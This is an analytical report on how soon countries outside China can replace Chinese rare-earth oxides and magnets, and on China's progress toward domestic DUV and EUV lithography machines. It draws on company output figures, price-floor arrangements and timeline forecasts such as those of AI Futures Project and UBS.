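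Most deposits outside China contain mainly light rare earths. In the year to June 2026, Lynas made 7,260 tonnes of NdPr, according to Lynas Rare Earths' *2026 Annual Report* (2026), but only 62 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium, a ratio of 117 to 1. MP expects to need about 200 tonnes of these two heavy elements for 10,000 tonnes of magnets, which would contain roughly 3,000 tonnes of NdPr, so its ratio would be 15 to 1. Magnets that stay cool, such as those in loudspeakers, need little or no dysprosium, but Lynas would still have far too little of the heavy elements if most of its NdPr went into electric-car motors.

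Those 62 tonnes are also small compared with demand. Japanese customs figures imply that Japan imported about 72 tonnes of dysprosium-iron alloy in the first half of 2024, before China tightened its controls. That is more than Lynas's output of dysprosium and terbium for a whole year. World consumption of the two elements is probably 3,000 to 4,000 tonnes a year, so Lynas probably supplied about 2% of it.

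The common figure of 90% for China's share of heavy rare-earth separation looks too low for dysprosium and terbium, at least if it refers to output. Lynas describes itself as the only commercial producer of both light and heavy rare-earth oxides outside China, and MP Materials did not expect commercial-scale heavy rare-earth production until the last quarter of 2026.

Each heavy element also needs its own replacement supply. Samarium is used in magnets that work at high temperatures and yttrium in heat-resistant coatings, and extra dysprosium cannot make up for a shortage of either. Lynas made its first samarium oxide in March 2026 and expects to make yttrium in early 2028. Japan therefore cannot count on Lynas to end its yttrium shortage before 2028.

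### From oxide to a magnet that customers accept

A magnet maker cannot use oxides directly. A metal plant first dissolves them in molten salt and passes a current through it to get pure metal. For some heavy elements, it uses other high-temperature methods. The plant then melts the metal with iron and boron and cools the alloy quickly into thin flakes. The magnet factory grinds the flakes to powder, presses the powder in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, and bakes it into a solid block. Some factories then coat the magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heat it until the element spreads along the boundaries between the grains. This gives similar heat resistance with less of the scarce element.

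The IEA finds the tightest constraints in making metal and magnets. Few companies outside China build the electrolysis cells, alloy casters or presses, and buyers can wait several years for delivery. Iluka, an Australian mining company, reported its first commercial-scale production of dysprosium and terbium metal in October 2026, according to International Business Times' *Iluka Shares Rise 8% as Mineral Sands Miner Hits Rare Earths Milestones* (2026). Lynas has a preliminary agreement for a metal plant in Vietnam. It is also investing about A$50 million in the South Korean company JS Link, which plans a magnet factory with a capacity of 3,000 tonnes a year next to Lynas's plant in Malaysia.

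Qualification can add another year. In November 2025 MP Materials promised the first commercial output from its Texas magnet factory by the end of that year. The factory then had to pass customers' tests, and MP expected to send its first saleable magnets to General Motors in the last quarter of 2026. General Motors had signed its supply agreement in December 2021, so it would wait about five years for delivery. Shipments will grow slowly at first, because customers want to use up existing stocks and introduce the new magnets one vehicle programme at a time. MP does not expect the factory to reach full earnings until 2028.

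### Dates promised and dates met

| Project | Date promised | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas, dysprosium and terbium | Mid-2025 | First dysprosium in May 2025; 62 t of both in the year to June 2026 |
| Lynas, samarium | First half of 2026 | First oxide in March 2026 |
| Lynas, larger heavy plant | Full output in 2027–28 | Equipment on order; gadolinium due in the second half of 2027, yttrium in early 2028 |
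| MP, heavy separation | Commissioning in mid-2026 | First circuits running; commercial output due by the end of 2026 |
| MP, first magnet factory | Commercial output by the end of 2025 | Qualification complete; first shipments due by the end of 2026 |
| MP, second magnet factory | 2028 | Commissioning due in late 2028 |
| Iluka, Eneabba refinery | 2025, then 2027 | 65% complete |
| Serra Verde, Brazil | 6,500 t a year of mixed oxides by early 2027 | Heavy output not expected to rise fully until the end of 2027 |
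| Energy Fuels, Utah | Larger plant in 2029 | Heavy separation at pilot scale |

Established producers have mostly made their first product on time. Lynas promised samarium by mid-2026 (Argus Media, 2025) and produced it three months early. Large quantities are taking much longer. The 62 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium came from Lynas's first heavy circuit, which can process 1,500 tonnes of mixed heavy material a year. Press reports sometimes mistake that processing capacity for output. Even Lynas's NdPr plants were running at 75% of capacity in early 2026, according to Quartr's *Lynas Rare Earths (LYC) Q3 2026 earnings summary*.

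MP's heavy rare earths plant should make a bigger difference. Bloomberg's *Pentagon-Backed MP Materials to Start Rare Earths Plant in 2026* (2025) puts its planned output at about 200 tonnes a year of dysprosium and terbium, more than three times what Lynas made in its first full year. MP intends to use most of it in its own magnets, so other magnet makers may get little of it. MP has stockpiled several hundred tonnes of heavy feedstock but plans to process 3,000 tonnes a year, so it will need a steady flow from its mine and other suppliers.

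Companies without a working plant have fallen further behind their plans. When Iluka approved the Eneabba refinery in 2022, it expected to start production in 2025 and spend A$1.0 billion to A$1.2 billion. The budget is now A$1.7 billion to A$1.8 billion, of which Iluka had spent A$1.24 billion by October 2026. Serra Verde began commercial production from a Brazilian clay deposit in early 2024 with a stated capacity of 5,000 tonnes a year, but USGS recorded only 20 tonnes for all of Brazil that year. Serra Verde also produces a mixed concentrate, which another company has to separate.

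USA Rare Earth bought the British metal maker Less Common Metals in late 2025 and planned to start its first magnet line in Oklahoma in early 2026, but it does not expect to open its Texas mine before late 2028. In Europe, the Canadian company Neo Performance Materials opened a magnet factory in Estonia in September 2025 with an initial capacity of about 2,000 tonnes a year. The French company Carester planned to begin separating about 600 tonnes a year of dysprosium and terbium at Lacq at the end of 2026. That would be nearly ten times Lynas's recent output, but the estimates below exclude it until production begins.

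### Price floors and guaranteed buyers

The US Department of Defense set MP's ten-year price floor at $110 per kilogram of NdPr. In simplified form, the government pays

payment per kilogram = max(0, 110 − market price)

In June 2025 the average price in China was $55 per kilogram, so the government would have paid MP another $55. A year later the price had risen to $100.80. MP expected to sell about 1,000 tonnes in the last quarter of 2026 and receive roughly $8 per kilogram from the government, or $8 million. At the June 2025 price, the same tonnage would have cost the government about $55 million. The guarantee costs most when Chinese supplies are cheap, which is also when a plant without a guarantee would be most likely to close, as Molycorp's did.

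Lynas has a similar arrangement with Japan. Until 2038 a Japanese state-backed company will buy 5,000 tonnes of NdPr a year at no less than $110 per kilogram, and if the price exceeds $150, Lynas will share up to $10 million a year of the gain. The US Department of Defense has agreed to buy $96 million of light and heavy oxides, also paying at least $110 per kilogram for NdPr, according to Metalnomist's *Lynas samarium oxide output marks another step*. Contracts with a price floor now cover more than half of Lynas's output.

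These price floors protect NdPr, but heavy rare earths have weaker guarantees. Japan will take half of Lynas's heavy oxides on terms that leave Lynas no worse off than selling to someone else, which secures a customer but doesn't set a minimum price. Heavy producers can manage without a minimum for now because European prices for dysprosium and terbium are about five times Chinese prices, according to *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies (BOFIT). But Rosenthal doesn't expect such high prices to last, and a bank considering a 15-year loan for a separation plant probably wouldn't count on them.

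Governments and large customers have also put in capital. The Defense Department took a 15% stake in MP and is financing a 49% stake in a planned Saudi refinery. Apple made a $500 million deal to buy magnets from MP and expects to start receiving them in 2027. A US government lender offered Serra Verde up to $465 million, and Australia is lending Iluka much of the cost of its refinery. This money gets plants built sooner, but an equity stake doesn't guarantee buyers for the output. A price floor combined with a purchase contract guarantees both a buyer and a minimum price.

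BOFIT cites a warning by Oxford Economics that such support could create surplus capacity and leave rare earths permanently more expensive outside China. Carmakers could afford this, since rare earths make up less than 1% of a vehicle's value, according to IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). Independent magnet makers would find it harder, because rare earths account for around 40% of their costs and their Chinese competitors would pay less for them.

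### Expensive equipment and scarce ore

China banned exports of rare-earth processing technology in 2023, so American companies have had to develop their own expertise while building their plants. In June 2026 China also put MP and USA Rare Earth on its export control list. The estimated cost of Lynas's larger heavy rare-earth plant rose from A$180 million in October 2025 to A$294 million nine months later, partly because Lynas avoided Chinese equipment, which is cheaper, and partly because customers wanted purer products than the original design could deliver.

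More money may not solve the shortage of heavy ore. Nick Trickett of S&P Global argues that producers can reduce the cost of energy and regulation, but "you can't solve geology." Trickett also points out that two or three new mines could noticeably change the supply of some elements because the markets are so small. Brazil seems the most promising place for new mines. Meteoric Resources is developing a large clay deposit there and hopes to begin production in 2028.

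MP's chief executive, James Litinsky, is more pessimistic about new projects. He said in 2025 that most of those then seeking investors "simply will not work at virtually any price," according to Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025). Litinsky has an interest in discouraging competitors for public money, but the record so far gives his view some support. Nearly all of the increase in NdPr output outside China since 2024 has come from Lynas and MP, which already had mines and separation plants.

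Using fewer rare earths could help sooner than opening new mines. Japan's total demand for rare earths is 30% below its 2010 level, which the IEA attributes to policies the government coordinated with industry. Recycling will take longer, since the magnets in today's electric cars will not become scrap for many years. The IEA expects recycling to reduce the need for newly mined material by up to 35% by 2050.

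### What the forecasts measure

| Forecast | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | Refining of magnet rare earths | China's share falls from 85% in 2025 to 70% in 2035 |
| S&P Global, Visible Alpha | Output of seven listed producers | China's share falls from 68% in 2026 to 63% in 2030 |
| Adamas Intelligence | Neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium | Significant shortages by 2030–35 |
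| G7 target | Purchases by G7 members | No more than 60% from any one country outside the G7 by 2030 |

The S&P estimate (Gupta 2026) adds up analysts' forecasts for only seven listed companies, so the drop of five percentage points it projects for China over four years is not a drop in China's share of the world market. The total includes MP's mixed concentrate as well as separated oxides, which makes it a poor measure of who can separate rare earths, and it does not distinguish heavy from light elements. It also assumes that Iluka will make 13,000 tonnes in 2028, only a year after opening. Thakare and Verma, in *How China's Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification*, are similarly optimistic and expect Iluka and another Australian project, Arafura's Nolans, to deliver about 23,000 tonnes a year by 2028. Given how long Lynas took to reach high output, both forecasts are probably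 a few years too early.

The IEA's forecast is more useful because it covers refining specifically, though it assumes that planned projects open on schedule. A fall in China's share from 85% to 70% would also matter more than it appears to, because it would double the share refined elsewhere from 15% to 30%. If countries outside China account for 40% of world demand, including the rare earths in the magnets they import, they can meet 38% of their own demand when China refines 85% of the total and 75% when it refines 70%. Their shortfall in a complete cut-off would therefore drop from 62% of demand to 25%. If China's share fell to 50%, they could meet all of their demand.

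In *China's rare earth clampdown backfired*, an interview with Mining.com, Gracelin Baskaran argues that full independence is unnecessary. Baskaran, who leads work on critical minerals at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wants to reduce China's share of heavy rare-earth separation from about 90% to roughly half. Baskaran thinks China has leverage now but that its leverage "will only go down."

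The supply of light rare earths from outside China is probably growing faster than demand. McKinsey expects Western demand for separated rare earths to reach 50,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year by the mid-2030s, according to The Northern Miner. If that follows the 50% growth the IEA expects outside China, demand is now roughly 33,000 to 47,000 tonnes a year and rises by about 2,000 tonnes each year. Lynas and MP together raised their NdPr output from about 7,000 tonnes in 2024 to an annual rate of 12,400 tonnes in late 2026, an increase of more than 2,500 tonnes a year. The new contracts also make it less likely that cheap Chinese supplies will reverse the gain, as they partly did in Japan.

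The case is weaker for heavy rare earths and magnets. If countries outside China use 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium and their demand also grows by half in a decade, it will rise by 60 to 80 tonnes each year. Lynas's output in the year to June 2026 would roughly cover one year of that growth. MP's 200 tonnes should put supply ahead of the growth in demand in 2027, but not by much until another large plant opens. The shortages that Adamas forecasts would also help China, because a threat to withhold supplies is more serious when nobody else has any to spare. Over time, though, the resulting high prices would attract more producers.

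Investment also favours mining over refining and magnet-making. According to the IEA, existing and announced projects outside China could mine more than 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths in 2035, but refine less than 40,000 and turn only about 18,000 into magnets. Buyers would therefore still depend on Chinese magnets. Baskaran describes a mine without a processing plant, or a processing plant without a manufacturer to buy from it, as a stranded asset.

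### How long the dependence is likely to last

The armed forces need much smaller quantities of rare earths than the civilian economy. At $110 per kilogram, the Pentagon's $96 million contract with Lynas would buy about 870 tonnes of NdPr over four years, which is less than 2% of what Lynas and MP would produce in that time at current rates. It would buy fewer tonnes if the contract includes expensive heavy oxides. This is only a rough guide to defence demand, since the Pentagon has other suppliers and stocks, but it suggests that light oxides are no longer the main military problem. Shortages of samarium, yttrium and magnets that have passed military tests are harder to fix.

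| Supply outside China | Defence needs | Half of all outside demand | Nearly all outside demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light oxides (NdPr) | Already sufficient | 2030–2032 | 2035–2040 |
| Dysprosium and terbium oxides | 2027–2029 | 2031–2034 | Late 2030s |
| Magnets | 2028–2030 | 2033–2037 | About 2040 |

The estimates in this paragraph are rough. At full production, Lynas (10,700 tonnes), MP (5,400, the rate it briefly reached in the third quarter of 2026), Iluka (5,500) and Energy Fuels (6,000) would together make about 27,600 tonnes of light rare-earth oxides a year. Demand in 2030 should be between 42,000 and 58,000 tonnes, so these four could meet roughly half to two thirds of it. If all four ran at 75% of capacity, as Lynas did in early 2026, they would meet between 35% and 50%.

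MP, Energy Fuels and Carester together plan to produce about 1,100 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year, and Lynas and Iluka should add several hundred more. Demand outside China is probably 1,200 to 1,600 tonnes a year and rising. At their planned output, these plants could meet more than half of that demand by 2030, but most have never produced at that scale, and they may compete for the same scarce ore.

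Magnets come last because the announced factories would meet only about a third of demand outside China in 2035. They are also the part most likely to be ready earlier than estimated. MP expects its second factory to take a little over three years from announcement to commissioning, so a factory that a government orders in 2029 could be producing well before 2035 if it can get Western or Japanese equipment.

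A stockpile could cover part of the wait. The IEA estimates that storing a year of exposed imports would have a net running cost of about $200 million a year for all countries outside China combined. Filling the stockpile would be harder, because China's export licences limit how much foreign companies can buy beyond their immediate needs. Governments would have to buy mostly from Lynas, MP and other new producers, whose customers already want everything they make.

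## China's progress on its own lithography machines

China has leverage over buyers of rare earths, but it is subject to other countries' leverage in lithography. No EUV machine has reached a Chinese fab, because the United States pushed the Netherlands to block a sale in 2019. Dutch licences also limit which Chinese fabs can buy the better immersion DUV models. Buyers of dysprosium can at least turn to Lynas, but ASML is the only seller of EUV machines and had 98.7% of the immersion market in 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project and the online publication The Substrate. China therefore has to learn to build the machines itself.

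### What a lithography machine must do

A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. Each exposure covers an area about the size of a postage stamp, so the machine has to move the wafer and repeat the exposure roughly a hundred times.

In an immersion DUV machine, a laser produces the light and glass lenses focus it. Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors. To make the light, a laser hits tens of thousands of tiny drops of molten tin every second and turns them into plasma. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors. The source therefore has to be powerful, about 600 W in ASML's production machines.

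The wafer sits on a stage that has to stop, start and change direction very quickly without losing its position. The photoresist on the wafer, which is separate from the machine, has to react to the right wavelength and leave clean edges. A resist made for DUV light isn't suitable for EUV.

Whether a fab can use the machine depends largely on its throughput, the number of wafers it exposes in an hour, and its overlay, the error in placing one pattern on top of another. ASML's best immersion model exposes 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). At that rate each wafer takes about 11 seconds, and 2.5 nm is roughly the width of ten silicon atoms.

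A simplified calculation shows why a working machine can still be uneconomical for a fab. ASML's immersion machines cost close to $90 million, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. If a fab runs one 90% of the time for ten years, the purchase price works out to about $3.50 for each pass of a wafer. A new rival machine that exposes 100 wafers an hour and runs half the time would cost about $10 a pass over the same period, even at half the price.

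Yield matters more to a fab than the price of the machine. A wafer that needs 30 passes uses about $104 worth of ASML machine time. If the finished wafer is worth $10,000, each percentage point of yield is worth $100. A free machine that lowered yield by two points would save the fab $104 per wafer but lose it $200. A government that gives such machines away also has to pay for the ruined chips or force the fab to bear the loss.

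### How long ASML took

Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, the optics, the masks and the vacuum environment each needed around ten years of research and gradual improvement before they were nearly ready for high-volume manufacturing.

| Year | Step in ASML's EUV programme |
|---|---|
| 1997 | American consortium begins commercial development; ASML joins in 1999 |
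| 2006–2008 | Demonstration machines go to customers |
| 2010 | First full prototype |
| 2013 | Current platform |
| 2017–2018 | First machines for high-volume manufacturing |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC use EUV commercially, at 7 nm |
| 2020 | TSMC uses EUV for 5 nm chips |

ASML took 12 to 14 years to go from demonstration EUV machines to commercial 5 nm production, and the whole effort took 23 years. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) dates TSMC's adoption of EUV to 2018, a year earlier than the table does, but TSMC made its first 7 nm chips entirely with immersion DUV.

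ASML spent some of this time on dead ends, such as trying xenon as the plasma material before it chose tin. It also spent years running real wafers with its customers, and the TSMC director responsible for EUV described ASML and TSMC as "one team". TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep the work going. Canon and Nikon, which had been major lithography companies for decades, never brought an EUV machine to market.

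### Making 7 nm chips on imported machines

China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, makes 7 nm chips with ASML's immersion DUV machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that SMIC bought these machines before export restrictions took effect. The chips are therefore not evidence that China can do without ASML. SMIC's newest process, N+3, which is used to make the processor in some Huawei phones, depends on the same machines. SMIC has also tried to make 5 nm chips with them, apparently without a workable yield.

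With repeated patterning, the lines from the second mask have to fit exactly into the gaps left by the first. If the finished lines should be 20 nm wide with 20 nm between them, an overlay error of 2.5 nm makes the gaps 17.5 nm and 22.5 nm, which the design can probably tolerate. An error of 8 nm makes them 12 nm and 28 nm, and many chips will fail. Overlay therefore matters much more at 7 nm than at 28 nm, where one exposure per layer is usually enough.

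SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but an invented example illustrates how using DUV instead of EUV reduces the output of good chips. Suppose a chip has ten layers with very fine lines, and each pass ruins 1% of the chips. Then 90% of the chips survive these layers with one EUV pass per layer, compared with 67% with four DUV passes per layer. The fab using DUV also needs four times as many exposures for these layers, so it gets less than a fifth as many good chips per exposure as a fab using EUV. If each pass ruined 2%, it would get about a seventh as many.

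Fabs can avoid some exposures by depositing material along the sides of printed lines and etching away the rest, which doubles the number of lines, but this takes time and adds work for other tools. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* calls SMIC's approach far more expensive and less efficient than EUV, even though it prints some very small features.

Defects also do more damage to AI processors than to phone chips, because AI processors are larger. If defects fall at random, the yield is approximately

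Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of 1 cm² has a yield of 82%, but an AI processor of 6 cm² has a yield of only 30%.

AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The total stock is larger, because Chinese fabs also bought machines before and after those years. They can still import one 7 nm-capable immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, under Dutch licence, but not for their most advanced plants. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, and Tom's Hardware puts it at about 20% for 2026.

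The installed machines need spare parts and maintenance, and the MATCH Act would stop ASML from servicing machines at leading Chinese chipmakers. Some fabs are already preparing by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market. Without new machines, SMIC can raise its 7 nm output only by improving its yield, using fewer exposures per wafer or moving machines from other products.

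### A forecast based on ASML's history

AI Futures Project forecasts when China will have immersion DUV machines capable of 7 nm and EUV machines capable of 5 nm in large-scale commercial use. It estimates each date in two ways.

The industry-level method measures how long the world's chip industry took from starting work on a technology to using it commercially. It then adds that interval to the year in which China started:

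China's date = China's start + (commercial use elsewhere − start elsewhere)

The product-level method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML took from there:

China's date = year of China's machine + (ASML's milestone − year of ASML's equivalent)

| Milestone | Method | Early date | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | Industry | 2002 + (2018 − 1988) = 2032 | 2011 + (2018 − 1991) = 2038 |
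| 7 nm with immersion DUV | Product | 2025 + (2015 − 2007) = 2033 | 2025 + (2018 − 2007) = 2036 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Industry | 2015 + (2020 − 1997) = 2038 | 2021 + (2020 − 1997) = 2044 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Product | 2025 + (2020 − 2008) = 2037 | 2025 + (2020 − 2006) = 2039 |

For DUV, the industry-level method counts from 1988, when Nikon delivered the first DUV research machine, or from 1991, when ASML shipped its first DUV model, to TSMC's 7 nm chips in 2018. The count for China starts in 2002, when the state-backed toolmaker Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was new, or in 2011, when SMEE had its first DUV model. For EUV, the count for China starts with Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, or with the start of serious work in about 2021.

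In its product-level method, AI Futures Project compares a 28 nm prototype from the Huawei-linked company Yuliangsheng with ASML's immersion machines of 2007, and China's EUV prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. Its midpoint estimates are about 2035 for DUV by either method, and 2041 or 2038 for EUV, depending on the method.

The ranges are less precise than they look, because they reflect different choices of dates, not probabilities, and nearly all the evidence comes from one company. The early DUV date of 2033 also measures something slightly different from the others. It is based on ASML's launch of the NXT:1980Di in 2015, three years before TSMC used immersion DUV for 7 nm chips. The industry-level date of 2032 seems too early, since SMEE started almost from nothing in 2002, whereas ASML grew out of work at the Dutch electronics company Philips. Chinese planners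 had to relaunch the effort in 2008, and counting from that year would give 2038.

Above all, both methods assume that China will move at ASML's speed. Applying other speeds to the product-level method gives these dates:

| Time China needs, compared with ASML | 7 nm with immersion DUV | 5 nm with EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 2029–2031 | 2031–2032 |
| Three quarters as long | 2031–2033 | 2034–2036 |
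| Equally long | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| Half as long again | 2037–2042 | 2043–2046 |

China could develop EUV machines faster than ASML did because it knows which approach worked. It can skip xenon, read decades of published research and take apart the ASML machines it owns. It has also hired former ASML engineers, and people involved said the EUV prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without them. Hackers have repeatedly broken into ASML's systems. The state is paying for work that private suppliers might consider too risky, and its third national chip fund has about $48 billion to spend on targets that include lithography. Demand is also stronger. ASML sold tens of its early EUV machines a year, mainly to fabs making phone chips, whereas China might want more than 100 a year for AI.

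AI might speed up the work. It could help write the millions of lines of code that EUV machines run on, and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. AI systems have improved a good deal since June 2026, so the case for expecting faster progress is probably stronger now. But engineers still have to polish mirrors, build lasers and wait for test wafers, and AI shortens these steps less.

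Several other differences could make China slower. ASML's suppliers, such as Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, already led the world before EUV, while many of China's grew out of university laboratories. SMIC has less experience than TSMC, so its engineers may find it harder to tell whether a defect comes from the lithography machine or from another step. Export controls on other advanced tools make it harder to build a production line to test a new machine on.

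Chinese fabs have also been reluctant to use Chinese lithography machines. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that domestic machines were "only theoretically usable" and that no chipmaker had dared to run one. As long as fabs can buy ASML machines, they have little reason to risk using Chinese ones.

### The DUV machines of 2026

On 27 July 2026, a month after the forecast, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion machines. A source told Reuters that the company was Shanghai Aishengna, which had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to supply the contract chipmakers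 SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Some critical parts came from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers had slowed production.

ASML's market value fell by roughly $44 billion after the report, which seems out of proportion to five machines, since ASML supplies about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. JP Morgan's analysts also pointed out that making a few machines is different from making them good enough for high-volume production, where they must stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

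The machines are 28 nm class, meaning they can print the features of a 28 nm chip in a single exposure. The Financial Times compared the design with ASML's NXT:1950i, released in 2008 or 2009. The new machines could in principle reach 7 nm with repeated patterning, as some reports claim, because ASML's 7 nm-capable models use the same wavelength and a similar lens aperture. In those models, ASML mainly improved overlay and throughput, but nobody has published either figure for the Chinese machine. Tom's Hardware expects that going below 10 nm will take redesigned machines and several more years of development.

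The reports and the forecast therefore measure different milestones. AI Futures Project already expected China to have a machine similar to the NXT:1950i in 2027. If Aishengna's 2026 machine is that good, the product-level method gives

2026 + (2015 − 2009) = 2032

for the early date, and

2026 + (2018 − 2009) = 2035

for the late one. Both are one year earlier than before. If the machines need another year of testing before they match the NXT:1950i, the dates don't change at all.

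But the news weakens one reason to expect a slow programme, since Chinese fabs are now testing domestic machines on their own lines. From the end of 2025 they also have to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, so the toolmakers should have customers even while their machines are inferior. These changes and the earlier start justify making the DUV forecast a year or perhaps two earlier, at about 2031 to 2035 by the product-level method.

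Later reports partly disagree about deliveries. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines, which Reuters had described as still to come. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026), the Financial Times reported in September that Yuliangsheng would make 12 machines by the end of the year. The two companies share staff and an address, so their programmes probably overlap, and adding the two figures would count some machines twice. The 12 may also include prototypes.

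SMIC and Huawei were testing the machines on relatively simple chips, and SMIC still relied on ASML for production. As of early December 2026, no fab had announced commercial chips made with a Chinese immersion machine. China has passed the prototype stage and is somewhere in qualification, but is still far from sufficient output. If Aishengna's machines exposed 100 wafers an hour and ran half the time, the 25 planned for 2026 and 2027 would expose about as many wafers as four of ASML's newest.

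At least some of these machines also contain parts that China cannot make. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, reports that Yuliangsheng's leading model has Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss sells its lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may come from the second-hand market, which might supply enough for a dozen machines but could hardly supply enough for 100 a year.

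Claims about SMEE's machines are a reason for caution. A shareholder wrote in 2023 that SMEE had developed a 28 nm immersion machine, but the post soon disappeared. When SMEE won a government contract for its SSC800/10 in December 2025, rumours again described it as a 28 nm machine. TrendForce found that it used 248 nm light, an older type of DUV with much lower resolution. SMEE said in March 2026 that its immersion machine was in the final stage of customer tests.

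In November SMEE said that Chinese suppliers made more than 90% of the key components in its machines for fabs, and that production was growing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). SMEE may depend on foreign suppliers more than that figure suggests, because the remaining components could include the lens or the laser, and the machines need both to work.

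### The EUV prototype

China's EUV programme is at a much earlier stage. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but by September 2026 it had not made a working chip, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme, which Huawei coordinates. The team built the prototype partly from old ASML machines and second-hand parts bought by intermediaries, and about 100 recent graduates take components apart to learn how to copy them.

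The government wants the machine to produce chips by 2028, but people involved consider 2030 more realistic. Meeting either date would be a notable achievement, though large-scale production would still be far off.

Chinese light sources are far too weak for a fab:

| Light source | Output or efficiency | ASML or commercial requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Langdao Silex, Shanghai | 15 W | About 600 W |
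| Harbin Institute of Technology | About 100 W | About 600 W |
| Lin Nan's group, Shanghai | 3.42% of laser energy becomes EUV light | About 5.5% |

*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15 W EUV light source in October 2026 and hopes to commercialise it in three to five years. An ASML machine exposes roughly 200 wafers an hour. If half the time spent on each wafer is exposure and the rest is moving and measuring it, the same machine with a 15 W source would expose about ten an hour. The source would also have to run day and night for months, which is often harder than reaching high power once.

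Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China could demonstrate one EUV system but doubts that it can develop one for high-volume manufacturing within a decade, according to The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026). Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that Ahn suspects some of the publicity is meant to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. State-funded laboratories also need to show results to win more money. These motives make public announcements a poor guide to how soon a machine will work in a fab, even if the prototypes are real.

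China might also produce EUV light in a different way. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to use a particle accelerator, which could supply light to several machines at once. The ring would be 100 to 150 metres around, and the project is still academic. Even with a very good light source, China would still lack the mirrors, stages, masks and resist.

### Why the forecasts disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what each forecaster means by success.

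| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 7 nm-capable machines in large-scale use, 2032–2038 | 5 nm-capable machines in large-scale use, 2037–2044 |
| UBS | High-volume production in two to five years, or 2028–2031 | Unlikely before about 2036 |
| SemiAnalysis (Dylan Patel) | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| People in the Shenzhen project | No date | Working chips around 2030 |

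UBS, a Swiss bank, studied patents for light sources and lasers and concluded that China was roughly where ASML stood in 2004, when ASML shipped its first immersion machine. ASML launched the NXT:1950i about five years later, so China could plausibly produce similar machines in quantity in two to five years. That is too short a time for China to reach 7 nm. TSMC used ASML's machines for 7 nm chips 14 years after 2004, and at the same pace China would get there in 2040. UBS is therefore not much more optimistic than AI Futures Project, although its DUV date is several years earlier.

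The Next Web concludes from the UBS forecast that Dutch licences for DUV machines could become ineffective in two to five years, which is probably too soon. The licences cover models such as the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, and a Chinese copy of the NXT:1950i would be a poor replacement for such a machine. But a fab could use the copies for less demanding layers and products and keep its ASML machines for the finest ones. Dutch leverage would then start to fall before China has its own machine that can make 7 nm chips.

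Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, made this forecast in March 2026. It may also be compatible with the others, because a fully Chinese DUV machine could be of the 28 nm class, and ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. If Patel meant machines for large-scale 7 nm production, China would have to develop them in about half the time ASML took.

RAND's forecasting programme and the public forecasting site Metaculus have also posed questions about Chinese lithography, but the forecasts depend heavily on the wording. One Metaculus question is about when China will make a "fully functional" EUV machine. A single prototype might qualify many years before a fab could rely on such machines, so forecasts of this kind are weak evidence of when the chokepoint will end.

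In an article, leading Chinese academics and industry executives proposed more modest goals for the five-year plan that ends in 2030: a secure supply chain for 28 nm chips, stable production at 14 nm, and a 7 nm trial line that uses only Chinese equipment. If the trial line succeeds on time, large-scale 7 nm production could follow in the early 2030s, which fits the early part of the AI Futures Project's range.

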